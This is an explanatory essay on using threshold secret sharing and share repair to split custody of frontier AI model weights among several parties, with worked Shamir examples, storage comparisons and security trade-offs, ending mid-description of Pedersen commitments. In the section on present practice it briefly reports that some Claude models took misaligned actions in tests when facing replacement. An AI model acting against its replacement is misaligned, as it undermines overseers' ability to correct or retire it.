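# Repairing lost key shares without reconstructing the secret: can it protect split custody of frontier model weights?

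## What split custody of model weights is, and why lost shares matter

In split custody, several organisations each hold one share of a secret, and only a set number of them acting together can use it. Cryptographers have had the mathematics for this since 1979. A few writers on AI policy now suggest something similar for the most capable AI models, so that no company or government could run or publish one on its own. Such an arrangement has to last for years, and over that time holders lose shares, for example when a storage device fails or the only employee who knew the passphrase leaves. Published protocols for share repair let the other holders rebuild a lost share without putting the secret together. Nobody designed these protocols for AI models, and how far they could protect one is an open question.

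### Frozen weights and stolen copies

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, calls "the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". Frontier models are the most capable models of their day. Anyone who has the weights of such a model, the software to load them and enough suitable computers can run it without the developer's help. Frozen weights are the final weights of a trained model that its owner neither changes nor runs, which makes them the easiest case for custody.

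A thief who copies a weight file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and catching the thief does not bring the copies back. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes published weights as "instantly distributable digital files" and compares them to encryption rather than centrifuges. An inspector can find and seal a centrifuge, but stolen weights are no easier to seal than published ones.

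A developer that serves a model over the internet can filter requests and cut off abusive users, but it has no such control over someone running a private copy. The copy keeps the refusals built in by training, but they may not last long. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a series of studies on fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) and concludes that people can use it to adapt models for malicious purposes, often with little data.

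Security specialists worry most about theft by states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth. (Three of the authors work for a firm that sells AI security services, a conflict the paper discloses.) *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that security that can stop the most capable states could take many years to build. It adds that, under an international agreement, another party would have to be able to verify that the weights are safe from insiders as well, which ordinary corporate security does not require.

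### Why several organisations might want joint control

Good security protects a company's model from outsiders and disloyal staff, but it does not protect anyone else from the company, or from a government that can give the company orders. Partners who jointly pay for a model, or who agree to shelve one, may want protection that does not depend on trusting whoever holds the weights.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which a model can be trained or run only if all the parties agree. Its examples are investors who jointly fund a model but have different requirements for it, and state-backed institutes from several countries that do research together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a regulatory measure called "model locking", in which AI chips would encrypt the weights during training and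 an oversight body would control the decryption keys. A more advanced version would require several parties to authorise a release jointly. The paper acknowledges that locking would not stop the laboratory that trained the model from misusing it internally. Split custody likewise does not protect against misuse of a full copy that somebody already has.

The simple ways of sharing control of model weights work badly. If nine parties each keep a full copy, a thief has nine places to try and any one party can act alone. If they cut the file into nine pieces, each party holds a real part of the model, and losing one piece leaves the model incomplete. Holding one piece also makes the rest easier to reconstruct, so researchers studying this second method, called "model splitting", have measured how much computing a single party would need to rebuild the whole model from its own piece.

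*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also raises the possibility of splitting every parameter into cryptographic shares and running the model on the shares, using secure multi-party computation. Speed is the obstacle, because the encrypted deep learning systems the paper cites run about 100 times slower than ordinary ones. Nobody runs a frozen model, so storing one as shares avoids this slowdown.

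### Secret sharing and Shamir's scheme

Secret sharing avoids both faults of cutting up the file. *A survey and refinement of repairable threshold schemes* (Laing and Stinson, 2018) defines a threshold scheme as one in which any t of n custodians can compute a secret from their shares, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. A dealer creates the shares and gives one to each custodian (called a "player" in the cryptographic papers). Such a scheme is usually called "t of n", and t is the threshold.

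Adi Shamir and George Blakley each published such a scheme in 1979. In Shamir's, the dealer hides the secret in a random polynomial curve of degree t−1 and gives each custodian one point on it. It takes t points to determine the curve, just as it takes two to determine a straight line and three to determine a parabola. With one point fewer, the curve could still take any value at any other position.

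All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than n, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder on division by p. The dealer constructs a polynomial f whose constant term, f(0), is the secret and whose other t−1 coefficients are random numbers below p. Custodian 1 receives f(1), custodian 2 receives f(2), and so on. The dealer then has to erase the polynomial.

Take p = 31, five custodians, a threshold of three and the secret 7. Suppose the dealer draws the random coefficients 3 and 5. The polynomial is

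f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 31)

and the shares are:

| Custodian | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 + 5 = 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 + 20 = 33 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 + 45 = 61 | 30 |
| 4 | 7 + 12 + 80 = 99 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 + 15 + 125 = 147 | 23 |

To recover the secret, three custodians find the one parabola through their points and read off its value at zero. This is interpolation, and in practice it comes down to a weighted sum. Each custodian's share gets a multiplier that depends only on which custodians take part: for custodian i, multiply together j/(j−i) for every other participant j. For custodians 1, 2 and 3 the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, so

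3·15 − 3·2 + 1·30 = 69 = 7 (mod 31).

Any other three custodians would also work. For custodians 2, 4 and 5, calculating the multipliers involves dividing by 3, which modulo 31 means multiplying by 21, because 3·21 = 63 leaves remainder 1. The multipliers are 24, 26 and 13, and 24·2 + 26·6 + 13·23 = 503, which again leaves remainder 7.

Now suppose that only custodians 1 and 2 get together, with shares 15 and 2. They know two points on a parabola and want its value at zero. For every candidate secret from 0 to 30 there is exactly one parabola that passes through that value at zero and through both of their points. Four of the 31 look like this:

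| If the secret were | the polynomial would be | and share 3 would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 29x + 17x² | 23 |
| 7 | 7 + 3x + 5x² | 30 |
| 8 | 8 + 17x + 21x² | 0 |
| 20 | 20 + 30x + 27x² | 12 |

The two custodians cannot use their shares to rule out any row or to judge one row more likely than another. The dealer chose the two coefficients uniformly from 31² = 961 possible pairs, and for each candidate secret exactly one of those pairs produces the shares 15 and 2. Seeing the shares should therefore not change what the custodians believe about the secret. The same argument works for any t−1 shares under any threshold t.

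This also holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. A faster computer can list the 31 parabolas sooner, but the attacker still has no reason to prefer one of them. Most encryption in daily use offers only computational security, which depends on some calculation being too hard to carry out. The difference matters for a secret that has to last for decades, because nobody knows what attackers will be able to calculate by then.

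The argument depends on modular arithmetic. With ordinary whole numbers, custodian 2 would hold 33, which is the secret plus 2·3 plus 4·5. The two added terms are even whatever the coefficients are, so custodian 2 could infer from an odd share that the secret is odd. Taking remainders modulo 31 prevents this inference.

The guarantee assumes that the dealer has forgotten the secret. It also doesn't cover false shares, because plain Shamir sharing does not check what custodians submit. If custodian 3 reports 0 instead of 30, the table shows that the group recovers 8, with no sign of an error.

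### A proposal: nine countries, six of whom must agree

The most concrete proposal for splitting frontier weights among governments is a short passage in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research organisation Forethought on 26 January 2026. The author defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Several governments would develop it together in a body modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

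"If technically feasible", the project would encrypt its weights and distribute parts to each founding member, and decryption would require two thirds of them to agree. With nine founding members, this is a 6-of-9 threshold in secret-sharing terms. Forethought proposes this because the United States might defect, for instance by taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, which would hold 52% of the votes but only one of the nine shares. If the split copy of the weights were the only one, seizing the data centres would not be enough to run the model.

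The cryptographic rule does not quite match the voting rule. Releasing weights is a major decision, which needs two thirds of both the votes and the founding members. The United States has 52% of the votes, so it could block a release. But a 6-of-9 scheme counts each founder equally, so any six of the other eight could decrypt the weights without the United States.

Such points should not count heavily against the note, because its author calls it closer to work in progress than to Forethought's usual publications, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and has no current plans to take that line of research further. The technical description goes no further than a footnote suggesting Shamir's scheme "or a similar method". The note does not explain who would create the shares, what would happen if a country lost one, or whether a "part" is a piece of the encrypted file or a share of the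 key. The proposal is a useful running example because it names the custodians and sets a number, which other proposals for joint control mostly do not.

### Present practice: one company, its own archive

Today, developers simply decide whether to keep their retired frontier models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", since some users value particular old models and researchers want to study them. It also made the promise because some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement, and because models may have interests of their own, a possibility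 it considers speculative.

In the constitution it later wrote for Claude, Anthropic allows exceptions to this promise in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. It also commits to trying to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist, but does not specify how. As of December 2026, the commitment still stands on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which also lists eight models retired during the year, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Paying customers could still use Claude Opus 3 after its retirement in January, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, although the company did not promise the same for every later model.

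This is custody by a single organisation. The commitment gives no outside party a share of the weights or a say in their use, and it does not describe how Anthropic stores them. The company has reason to prefer this arrangement, since each additional custodian is another place to attack. But the archive then depends on the survival, competence and good intentions of one firm. It is hard to see how Anthropic could keep its promise to preserve the weights beyond the life of the company unless someone else holds at least part of what is needed to recover them.

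The commitment also shows why the weights must stay recoverable as well as safe from theft. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point, and it could not do so if nobody could open the archive.

### Has anyone applied share repair to weights?

Nobody appears to have applied share repair to model weights. Searches of the research literature found no paper on it, and no public deployment has come to light, though an undocumented private arrangement would not have turned up. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists splitting parameters into shares as a subject for future work. Neither that paper nor the passage on joint decryption in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* discusses lost shares.

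*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), the closest published work, uses a different method to protect a model that many strangers train and run together over a network. Each participant holds one stage, a consecutive block of the model's layers. An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until it had copied every stage. To counter this, participants holding neighbouring stages periodically draw a random invertible matrix. One multiplies the matrix into its stage's outgoing weights, the other multiplies the inverse into its stage's incoming weights, and both discard the matrix. The two changes cancel out, so the model behaves as before, but a stage copied before the change does not fit a neighbouring stage copied after it.

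In tests on two small language models, with roughly half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had essentially no effect on the quality of the models' predictions. Running the model took 3% longer with a change every 30 seconds. An attacker who joined mismatched stages and retrained the result still needed at least 60% of the data required to train a new model.

That last figure shows how the method differs from secret sharing. The method makes theft expensive, but a state that wanted the model badly enough could pay, whereas fewer than t of Shamir's shares reveal nothing about the secret, however much a thief spends. Long and colleagues considered cryptographic tools, including Shamir's, but rejected them because they would add too much overhead at scale for a model in constant use. That objection is much weaker when the weights are frozen. They also protect against loss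 by keeping several replicas of every stage. Custodians could copy their shares too, but every copy gives thieves another chance to steal the share.

### What a lost share costs

A 6-of-9 arrangement can lose three shares and still decrypt the model weights. A fourth loss makes decryption permanently impossible, because five shares reveal nothing about the secret, even to its rightful owners. The earlier losses also matter, because each one reduces the number of countries needed to block decryption. Blocking it takes four countries when all nine shares are intact, but only one after three are lost. Even experts lose shares. In 2025, an association of cryptographers cancelled an election because one trustee had lost part of the decryption key.

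Custodians can rarely ask the dealer for a replacement share. As Laing and Stinson point out, the dealer may no longer be reachable, and a dealer who still has the secret is the single point of control that the custodians wanted to avoid. The simplest alternative, according to *Introduction of Improved Repairing Locality into Secret Sharing Schemes with Perfect Security* (2017), is to recover the secret first and make a new share from it. Suppose custodian 4 in the small example loses its share. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 pool their shares, 15, 2 and 30, reconstruct 7 + 3x + 5x², and calculate that f(4) is 6. This restores custodian 4's share, but it also exposes the secret, 7, on the machine that did the calculation.

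With a frontier model, the same procedure would require six governments to send their shares to one place, where one machine would temporarily hold everything needed to decrypt the weights. Anyone who controlled that machine, openly or secretly, could take a copy that nobody could recall. The custodians split the secret to prevent this risk, but they would have to take it again after every loss for as long as the arrangement lasted.

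Share repair is meant to restore a lost share without anyone assembling the secret. The custodians who still have their shares act as helpers, sending messages from which the custodian who reports a loss, the claimant, can compute its old share. Laing and Stinson require that a coalition of up to t−1 custodians learn nothing about the secret, even if it pools everything its members have stored and every message they have sent or received, in this repair and all earlier ones. Their definition also assumes that every custodian carries out the repair correctly. The open question is how much of this guarantee remains when the secret unlocks a frontier model and the custodians are organisations that split it because they did not trust one another.

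## Choosing what to split: the weights or the key that decrypts them

The custodians first have to decide what to split. They could split the whole weight file into cryptographic shares, or encrypt the file and split only the release key, the short cryptographic key that decrypts it. They could also do without cryptography and each hold a piece of the network. The choice determines how much each custodian has to store and what a thief would have to do to get the model.

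### Handing out pieces of the network

Splitting a model into pieces requires the least computation of the options, and researchers have measured how poorly it protects the model. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) looked for a way for two parties to share control of a model during training without too much extra computation. Secure multi-party computation made each multiplication take more than 24 times as much computation, and homomorphic encryption, which calculates on encrypted numbers, more than 1,000 times as much. They instead proposed giving one party some of the layers and the other party the rest.

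This protects the model only if the missing layers are hard to replace. To find out, they devised a test called "model completion". They trained a network, reset one layer to random values, and counted the training steps needed to restore the original performance. They assumed the attacker had all the training data and everything in the network except the missing layer. The score is the number of retraining steps divided by the number of steps the original training took to reach the same performance. A score of 1 means the stolen part saved the attacker no training steps.

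Two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, needed roughly 35% to 45% of the original training to regain full performance in most runs. A thief might settle for less than full performance, which could take far less training. ResNet50 got 90% of the way from untrained to fully trained in 2% to 15% of the steps it had originally needed to reach that level, depending on which layer was missing. The size of the missing layer hardly mattered. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 parameters and one of its later layers has nearly 17 million, yet replacing either typically took about 40% of the original training.

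Programs trained to play video games were harder to complete, because a program with a scrambled layer plays badly and has to rediscover useful moves. Rainbow, one such program, needed about 70% of its original training, but only 39% to 52% if the attacker also had recordings of the trained program's play. All these figures are upper limits on the retraining an attacker would need, since Martic and colleagues tried four methods and thought it likely that much faster ones exist.

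Later results are mixed. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) withheld about a billion parameters from the language model Mistral-7B and 210 million from Phi-2. Fine-tuning on four sets of test questions left both models well short of their original accuracy. But a few question sets are very little data for relearning a billion parameters, and a state could collect far more. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) studied the theft of weights by measuring a chip's power consumption. On three small image networks, attackers who kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest needed substantially less training data than training from scratch would have required. The 60% that Long and colleagues measured for mismatched pieces comes from a simulation on a single machine, and their method assumes that most participants are honest.

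None of these experiments used a model of frontier size, so the percentages may not carry over. If they did, a thief with most of the pieces could get a frontier model for much less than the cost of training one from scratch, which would appeal to a rival developer or a state. The honest custodians would have to pay for the same retraining whenever one of them lost a piece.

Bare pieces also make a poor threshold scheme. If nine countries hold one piece each, all nine have to cooperate. To let any six recover the model, the dealer could cut it into 126 pieces, one for every possible group of five countries, and give each piece to the four countries outside that group. Any six countries would together hold the whole model, but any five would lack only one of the 126 pieces. Martic and colleagues expected completing a model to be easy when the missing parameters are spread thinly over all the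 layers.

### Sharing the whole file

Shamir's scheme removes this weakness. The dealer cuts the weight file into blocks of, say, 32 bytes and uses a separate random polynomial to split each block into shares. A 1-terabyte (TB) file has about 31 billion blocks. Each custodian receives one 32-byte value per block, so each custodian's full share is as large as the file.

In a perfect secret sharing scheme, every share must contain at least as much information as the secret. *Some Interesting Constructions for Secret Sharing Schemes* (Donovan, 1994) gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that one custodian's share contains less information than the secret. Any t−1 of the other custodians need only this share to recover the secret, so they can guess the share instead of the secret. There are fewer possible shares than possible secrets, so they will guess right more often than an outsider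 would. In a perfect scheme, t−1 custodians must do no better than an outsider, so such a share cannot exist.

The small example with the secret 7 shows the same thing. Custodians 1 and 2 hold the shares 15 and 2, so they can work out that the secret is custodian 3's share plus 8, modulo 31. If the scheme only ever gave custodian 3 a number from 0 to 9, they would know that the secret lay between 8 and 17, and could rule out 21 of the 31 possibilities without seeing custodian 3's share.

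Cryptographers express the limit as the information rate, the size of the secret divided by the size of one share. It can't exceed 1 in a perfect scheme, and Shamir's scheme reaches 1. A model with a trillion parameters fills 1 TB if each parameter takes one byte, and the policy research organisation RAND (2024) put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. Under Shamir's scheme, nine custodians of a 1 TB file would hold 9 TB between them. According to Laing (2018), in *Enhanced Threshold Schemes and their Applications*, a perfect scheme needs at least t−1 times as many random bits as the secret has, so the dealer would also need at least 5 TB of random data for a 6-of-9 arrangement.

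The main difficulty is handling the shares, not storing them, since 9 TB fits on one ordinary hard drive. A 1 TB share is far too big for the tamper-resistant devices that protect keys, and repairing one means sending at least 1 TB to the custodian who lost it. But only this option ensures that five custodians with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about the weights.

Ramp schemes make the shares smaller by giving up part of this guarantee. They have two thresholds. Groups up to the lower one learn nothing, groups that reach the upper one recover the secret, and groups in between learn part of it. Laing shows how to make such a scheme from Shamir's by turning one custodian's share into a second part of the secret. In the small example, the secret becomes the pair 7 and 15, and custodians 2 to 5 keep their shares, each now half the size of the secret. Any three can still find the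 parabola and read off both numbers. A single custodian cannot rule out any of the 961 possible pairs, but two can narrow them down to 31.

With thresholds t₀ and t₁, each share can be as small as 1/(t₁−t₀) of the secret, and in the usual "linear" version each custodian beyond the first t₀ reveals that same fraction. Nine countries with thresholds of three and six would each store a third of a terabyte. Four of them could learn a third of the information in the weights, and five could learn two thirds. Given the model-completion results, that is an uncomfortable amount. They would learn equations linking the weights rather than intact layers, and it is unknown how much such equations would help someone retrain the model.

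### Encrypting first

In the early 1990s the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk found a way to make shares much smaller without a leak of this kind, provided that the attacker's computing power is limited. Laing describes the construction, which goes as follows for a 6-of-9 arrangement:

1. The dealer generates a random key and encrypts the file with it.
2. The dealer shares the key with a perfect scheme such as Shamir's.
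3. The dealer splits the encrypted file into nine parts, any six of which are enough to rebuild it.
4. Each custodian receives one share of the key and one part of the encrypted file.

The third step uses information dispersal, which resembles Shamir's scheme without the randomness. The dealer takes six blocks of the encrypted file at a time, uses them as the six coefficients of a polynomial, and gives each custodian one value of that polynomial. Six values are enough to recover the polynomial and therefore all six blocks. Dispersal protects against loss but does not hide anything, since every coefficient is data. Each part is a sixth of the file, about 167 gigabytes (GB).

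A simpler design keeps the encrypted file whole, stores it in one or more places, and gives the custodians only key shares. AES, the standard cipher for files, takes keys of up to 32 bytes. Nine shares of a 32-byte release key total 288 bytes, however large the model is.

For a 1 TB file and nine custodians, the options compare like this:

| Design | Each custodian stores | Total | What any five custodians have |
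|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pieces, one each (all nine needed) | 111 GB | 1 TB | Five ninths of the model |
| Shares of the weights | 1 TB | 9 TB | No information about the weights |
| Ramp scheme, thresholds three and six | 333 GB | 3 TB | Two thirds of the information |
| Krawczyk's encrypt-then-share | 167 GB | 1.5 TB | Five sixths of the encrypted file, no key |
| Shares of the release key only | 32 bytes | 288 bytes, plus 1 TB per copy of the encrypted file | No key, and the encrypted file if they can get a copy |

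### The cipher sets the limit

When the key is split instead of the weights, the arrangement is no stronger than the cipher. Shamir's guarantee still covers the key, but anyone with the encrypted file can ignore the shares and attack the cipher. A thief with no shares can do this as well as five custodians can.

An attacker with unlimited computing power could decrypt the file by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys and keeping the one that produced a working model instead of noise. Preventing this requires a key as long as the file. Laing's example is the one-time pad, which combines each bit of the message with a fresh random bit of key. A one-time pad for a 1 TB file would need a 1 TB key, and the nine custodians would again have to store 9 TB of shares in total.

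Real attackers have too little computing power to find a 256-bit AES key by trying every possibility. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 10⁵¹ years on average. A large quantum computer could in principle cut the search to roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far too many to carry out. The security of AES depends on the unproven assumption that no shortcut exists. Cryptographers believe it because they have been attacking AES since the late 1990s without finding one that works in practice.

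An episode in July 2026 gives some reason to question the value of such a record. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of the HAWK scheme. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. Its designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com later reported.

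HAWK is a signature scheme, which lets people check who signed a message but does not encrypt anything. It rests on different mathematics from AES, so the attack does not carry over. AES has also been under review for more than ten times as long. Even an attack that halved the effective length of a 256-bit key would leave 2¹²⁸ possibilities, too many to search. The HAWK result should therefore cause very little worry about custody lasting a few years. Over several decades it is harder to be sure, because AI can now find in days some of what reviewers had missed for years.

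A thief can copy the encrypted file today and wait. If someone breaks the cipher in 2045, the thief can decrypt the old copy, even if the custodians have since replaced their key shares or re-encrypted their own copy with a better cipher. One known hedge is to encrypt the file twice from the start, with two unrelated ciphers and independent keys, so that a flaw in one cipher does not by itself expose the weights. The secret to be shared then grows to 64 bytes. Custodians who cannot accept even this risk have to split the weights themselves and store the larger shares.

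For most arrangements, splitting the key still looks better than splitting the weights. Thieves are much more likely to get in through a careless employee or a compromised server than by breaking AES, and the key's small shares are easier to guard.

### RAND's advice: few copies, closely watched

The encrypted file still has to be stored somewhere. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of them from security and AI companies or national security agencies, and set out five levels of protection for model weights, from Level 1, which should stop amateurs, to Level 5, which should plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. From Level 2 upwards, a company should keep all copies of its weights on a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems and its encryption keys in a key management system. Level 3 adds dedicated devices and requires several people to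 approve sensitive actions. Levels 4 and 5 isolate the stored weights, and Level 5 keeps them on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND stresses that strong protection for the main copy achieves little if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

Shares of the release key fit this advice best. The custodians can keep the encrypted file at one or two heavily guarded sites and spread only the key shares across nine countries. Sharing the weights creates nine large stores, although a thief would have to steal the shares from six of them to gain anything. Krawczyk's construction also needs nine sites. Bare pieces fit worst, because a break-in at any site yields a real part of the model.

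Small key shares, however, are easier to smuggle out than large files. RAND notes that terabytes are hard to move unnoticed, and its Level 4 calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At 1 megabyte per second, copying a 1 TB file would take more than 11 days. A 32-byte key share would pass through the same link at once, and an employee could write it on a slip of paper.

Share repair is also in some tension with RAND's Level 5, which includes an "irrecoverable key policy" that rules out alternative ways of accessing or retrieving a key. Share repair does not reveal the release key, but it recreates part of what is needed to reconstruct it, so a strict security officer might object. RAND was writing for companies that control their own weights, and at this level it puts security well ahead of availability. Custodians who have promised to keep a model recoverable for decades cannot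 give availability such low priority.

In 2024 RAND considered Level 5 impossible for the time being, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about purpose-built buildings. It describes Level 5 facilities for trained models, with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND says these facilities can be built today with proven technology, though it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. Such a facility could store the encrypted file and would also be a natural place to decrypt the weights for use.

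### Keeping the encrypted file alive

Nine intact key shares are useless if the encrypted file is gone. A custodian who hosts the only copy can also block a release by refusing to hand it over, even if enough shareholders approve the release. If the only encrypted file in Forethought's project were in an American data centre, the United States would have a veto that it lacks under the 6-of-9 rule.

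The custodians can store whole encrypted copies in several countries, but a thief would then have more places to steal one from and could keep it until the cipher fails. They can instead use Krawczyk's dispersal, which survives the loss of any three parts and leaves no single host in control. Two or three whole copies under different governments seem a reasonable compromise with RAND's advice.

Other custodians also need to know that a host still has its copy. The same problem arises with Anthropic's promise to preserve its retired models, since an outsider could not tell if a company deleted one. Under a recent proposal, a developer would register a fingerprint of the file when it archives a model, then publish a short proof at set intervals that it still holds a matching file. Anyone could check the proof without the developer releasing the file.

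Methods for such proofs already exist. In a simple version, the host divides the file into blocks and calculates a hash for each one, a short code that changes if the data changes. It then hashes the hashes together in pairs until one remains, and registers that one as the fingerprint. At each check, the host has to produce blocks picked by a public source of random numbers, along with the few intermediate hashes that connect them to the fingerprint. A host that had lost 1% of the file would fail a check of 460 random blocks 99 times out of 100. Smaller losses can go undetected, so the host adds redundant data beforehand that can repair them. The simple version publishes the blocks it checks, which does little harm if the file is encrypted, and more elaborate versions avoid publishing them.

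A valid proof does not show what is in the file. A developer could register and preserve a terabyte of zeros, so the proposal needs an independent auditor to confirm at the start that the fingerprint belongs to the real model. Encryption makes the auditor's job harder because an encrypted model and encrypted zeros look the same. The auditor would have to watch the encryption or see a test decryption, and also confirm that the key split into shares is the one that decrypts the file.

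A proof also does not show how many copies exist. Three hosts with identical files could all answer from a single copy, unless each host encodes its copy differently. Such a proof also cannot show that a developer has not kept an unencrypted copy of the weights.

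## Creating the shares and setting the threshold

### The dealer and the developer's own copies

The dealer in Shamir's scheme knows the secret. A dealer who keeps the release key can decrypt the weights alone with a copy of the encrypted file, however many custodians there are. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) noted a similar problem with executives who leave a company: a share counts as deleted only when its holder has made it inaccessible "even to himself". Nobody else can confirm that the holder has done this.

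With frontier weights, the developer's own copies of the model are a bigger problem than the key. The developer trained the model, so it already has the complete weights, probably in many places. Training runs save intermediate versions, and serving a model to customers puts copies on many machines. A developer could encrypt the file, split the key correctly among nine governments, erase the key, and still have an unencrypted copy of the weights on another drive. No secret sharing scheme can be used to verify that the developer deleted its copies, because the shares are the same whether or not other copies exist.

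An inspector can prove that a particular device has been wiped by filling its entire memory with random data and asking for all of it back. A device that can return the data has no room left for its old contents, but the test can't detect a copy on a drive in another building. In Forethought's nine-country project, most founders would have to trust whoever ran the site where the project encrypted its weights. They would need non-cryptographic evidence, such as records of where the weights had been, inspections and testimony from staff.

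Split custody is still useful to a developer that really does delete its copies, because a government cannot later force the developer to hand over a model it no longer has. "Model locking", the proposal to have chips encrypt weights during training, would leave fewer unencrypted copies to account for, but only for future models.

### Generating a key that nobody holds

Custodians don't need a dealer for the key if they create it together through distributed key generation, in which no one ever holds the whole key. Election systems use this method to keep votes secret from the officials who count them. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, contrasts it with Estonia's internet voting system, which has long decrypted every ballot with one key. That key is held in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and computes with them internally.

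In the threshold version, each custodian picks a random number and acts as its dealer. It hides the number in a random polynomial of degree t−1, keeps one point and sends one to every other custodian. Each custodian then adds up the points it holds. The sum of the polynomials is another polynomial of the same degree, so these totals are Shamir shares of the sum of all the random numbers, which nobody ever calculates.

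Suppose the five custodians in the small example choose 12, 4, 30, 9 and 14. These add up to 69, which leaves remainder 7 modulo 31. If their other coefficients add up to 3 and 5, the custodians get the same shares as before (15, 2, 30, 6 and 23) without any dealer knowing the secret, 7.

The custodians can also produce a public key, which lets anyone encrypt but not decrypt. This uses a second kind of arithmetic, with powers of a fixed number g, here 13, keeping only remainders on division by 311. Since 13³¹ leaves remainder 1, the exponents work modulo 31. Each custodian publishes 13 raised to their random number, which gives 146, 260, 24, 225 and 105. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product of the five, 224, equals 13⁷. Anyone can calculate the public key, 224, without knowing the private key, 7.

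With numbers this small, an outsider could find the 7 by trying all 31 exponents. Real systems have around 2²⁵⁶ possible exponents. Finding the exponent from a power is called the discrete logarithm problem, and there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to solve it at that size.

To protect a model, the developer's machine would encrypt the weight file with a fresh release key, encrypt the release key with the custodians' public key, and erase the original. Benaloh and colleagues stress that election trustees must check that the public key in use is the one they generated. The custodians would likewise have to check that the developer had not substituted its own key.

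Distributed key generation always produces a new random secret, so it cannot hide existing weights from people who already have them. The machine that encrypts the file sees both the weights and the release key. For a single frozen model, distributed key generation therefore offers little over an ordinary dealer, because a developer willing to keep the key could keep the file instead. It offers more when the dealer would otherwise be an outside body with no need to see the weights, or when the custodians want one key pair for a series of models.

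The public key also adds a long-term risk. A large quantum computer should not threaten 256-bit AES, but it could solve the discrete logarithm problem efficiently. A thief could therefore store the encrypted release key along with the weights until such a computer becomes available. Quantum-resistant forms of threshold encryption exist, but cryptographers have had less time to test them.

Benaloh and colleagues doubt that trustees in real elections are as independent as the theory requires. Few have the expertise, and they "typically all use identical software", often from a single supplier. Corrupt software could show every trustee what they expected to see while leaking all their keys. Nine governments could afford to write and inspect their own programs, but they would have to choose to do so. The simplest form of key generation, which requires every trustee for decryption, takes about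 a dozen lines of code. The code for the threshold form is so much longer that even an expert might be uncomfortable reviewing it during the ceremony.

### Checking shares against public commitments

A share looks like a random number, so a custodian cannot tell from the share alone whether the dealer sent the right one. Without a check, the custodians might discover a bad share only when they tried to release the weights. Verifiable secret sharing provides this check. Its aim, according to *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, is for all parties to hold "valid and consistent shares" even if the dealer is malicious.

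The best-known method dates from 1987 and comes from Feldman, in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*. The dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial: for the coefficient a_j, the commitment is A_j = g^(a_j). Custodian i, who has received the share s, checks that

g^s = A_0 · A_1^i · A_2^(i²) · … · A_(t−1)^(i^(t−1))

The right-hand side equals g^f(i), so the two sides match only if s is the correct point on the polynomial. For 7 + 3x + 5x², the commitments are 13⁷ = 224, 13³ = 20 and 13⁵ = 270. Custodian 2 has the share 2 and calculates 13² = 169. From the public list it calculates 224 · 20² · 270⁴, which also leaves remainder 169. If the dealer had sent 3 instead, the left-hand side would have been 20, and custodian 2 would have known to complain.

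A dealer cannot pass off a false share, even with unlimited computing power, because each power of g corresponds to exactly one exponent. However, secrecy is now only computational, because the first commitment is g raised to the secret. Anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem can calculate the release key from the public list without stealing any shares.

Torben Pedersen published a variant in 1991 that reverses this. The dealer draws another random polynomial with coefficients b_j and publishes

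C_j = g^(a_j) · h^(b_j)

where h is a power of g, but nobody knows which one. Custodian i receives a point s on the original polynomial and a point r on the extra one, and checks that

g^s · h^r = C_0 · C_1^i · C_2^(i²) · … · C_(t−1)^(i^(t−1))

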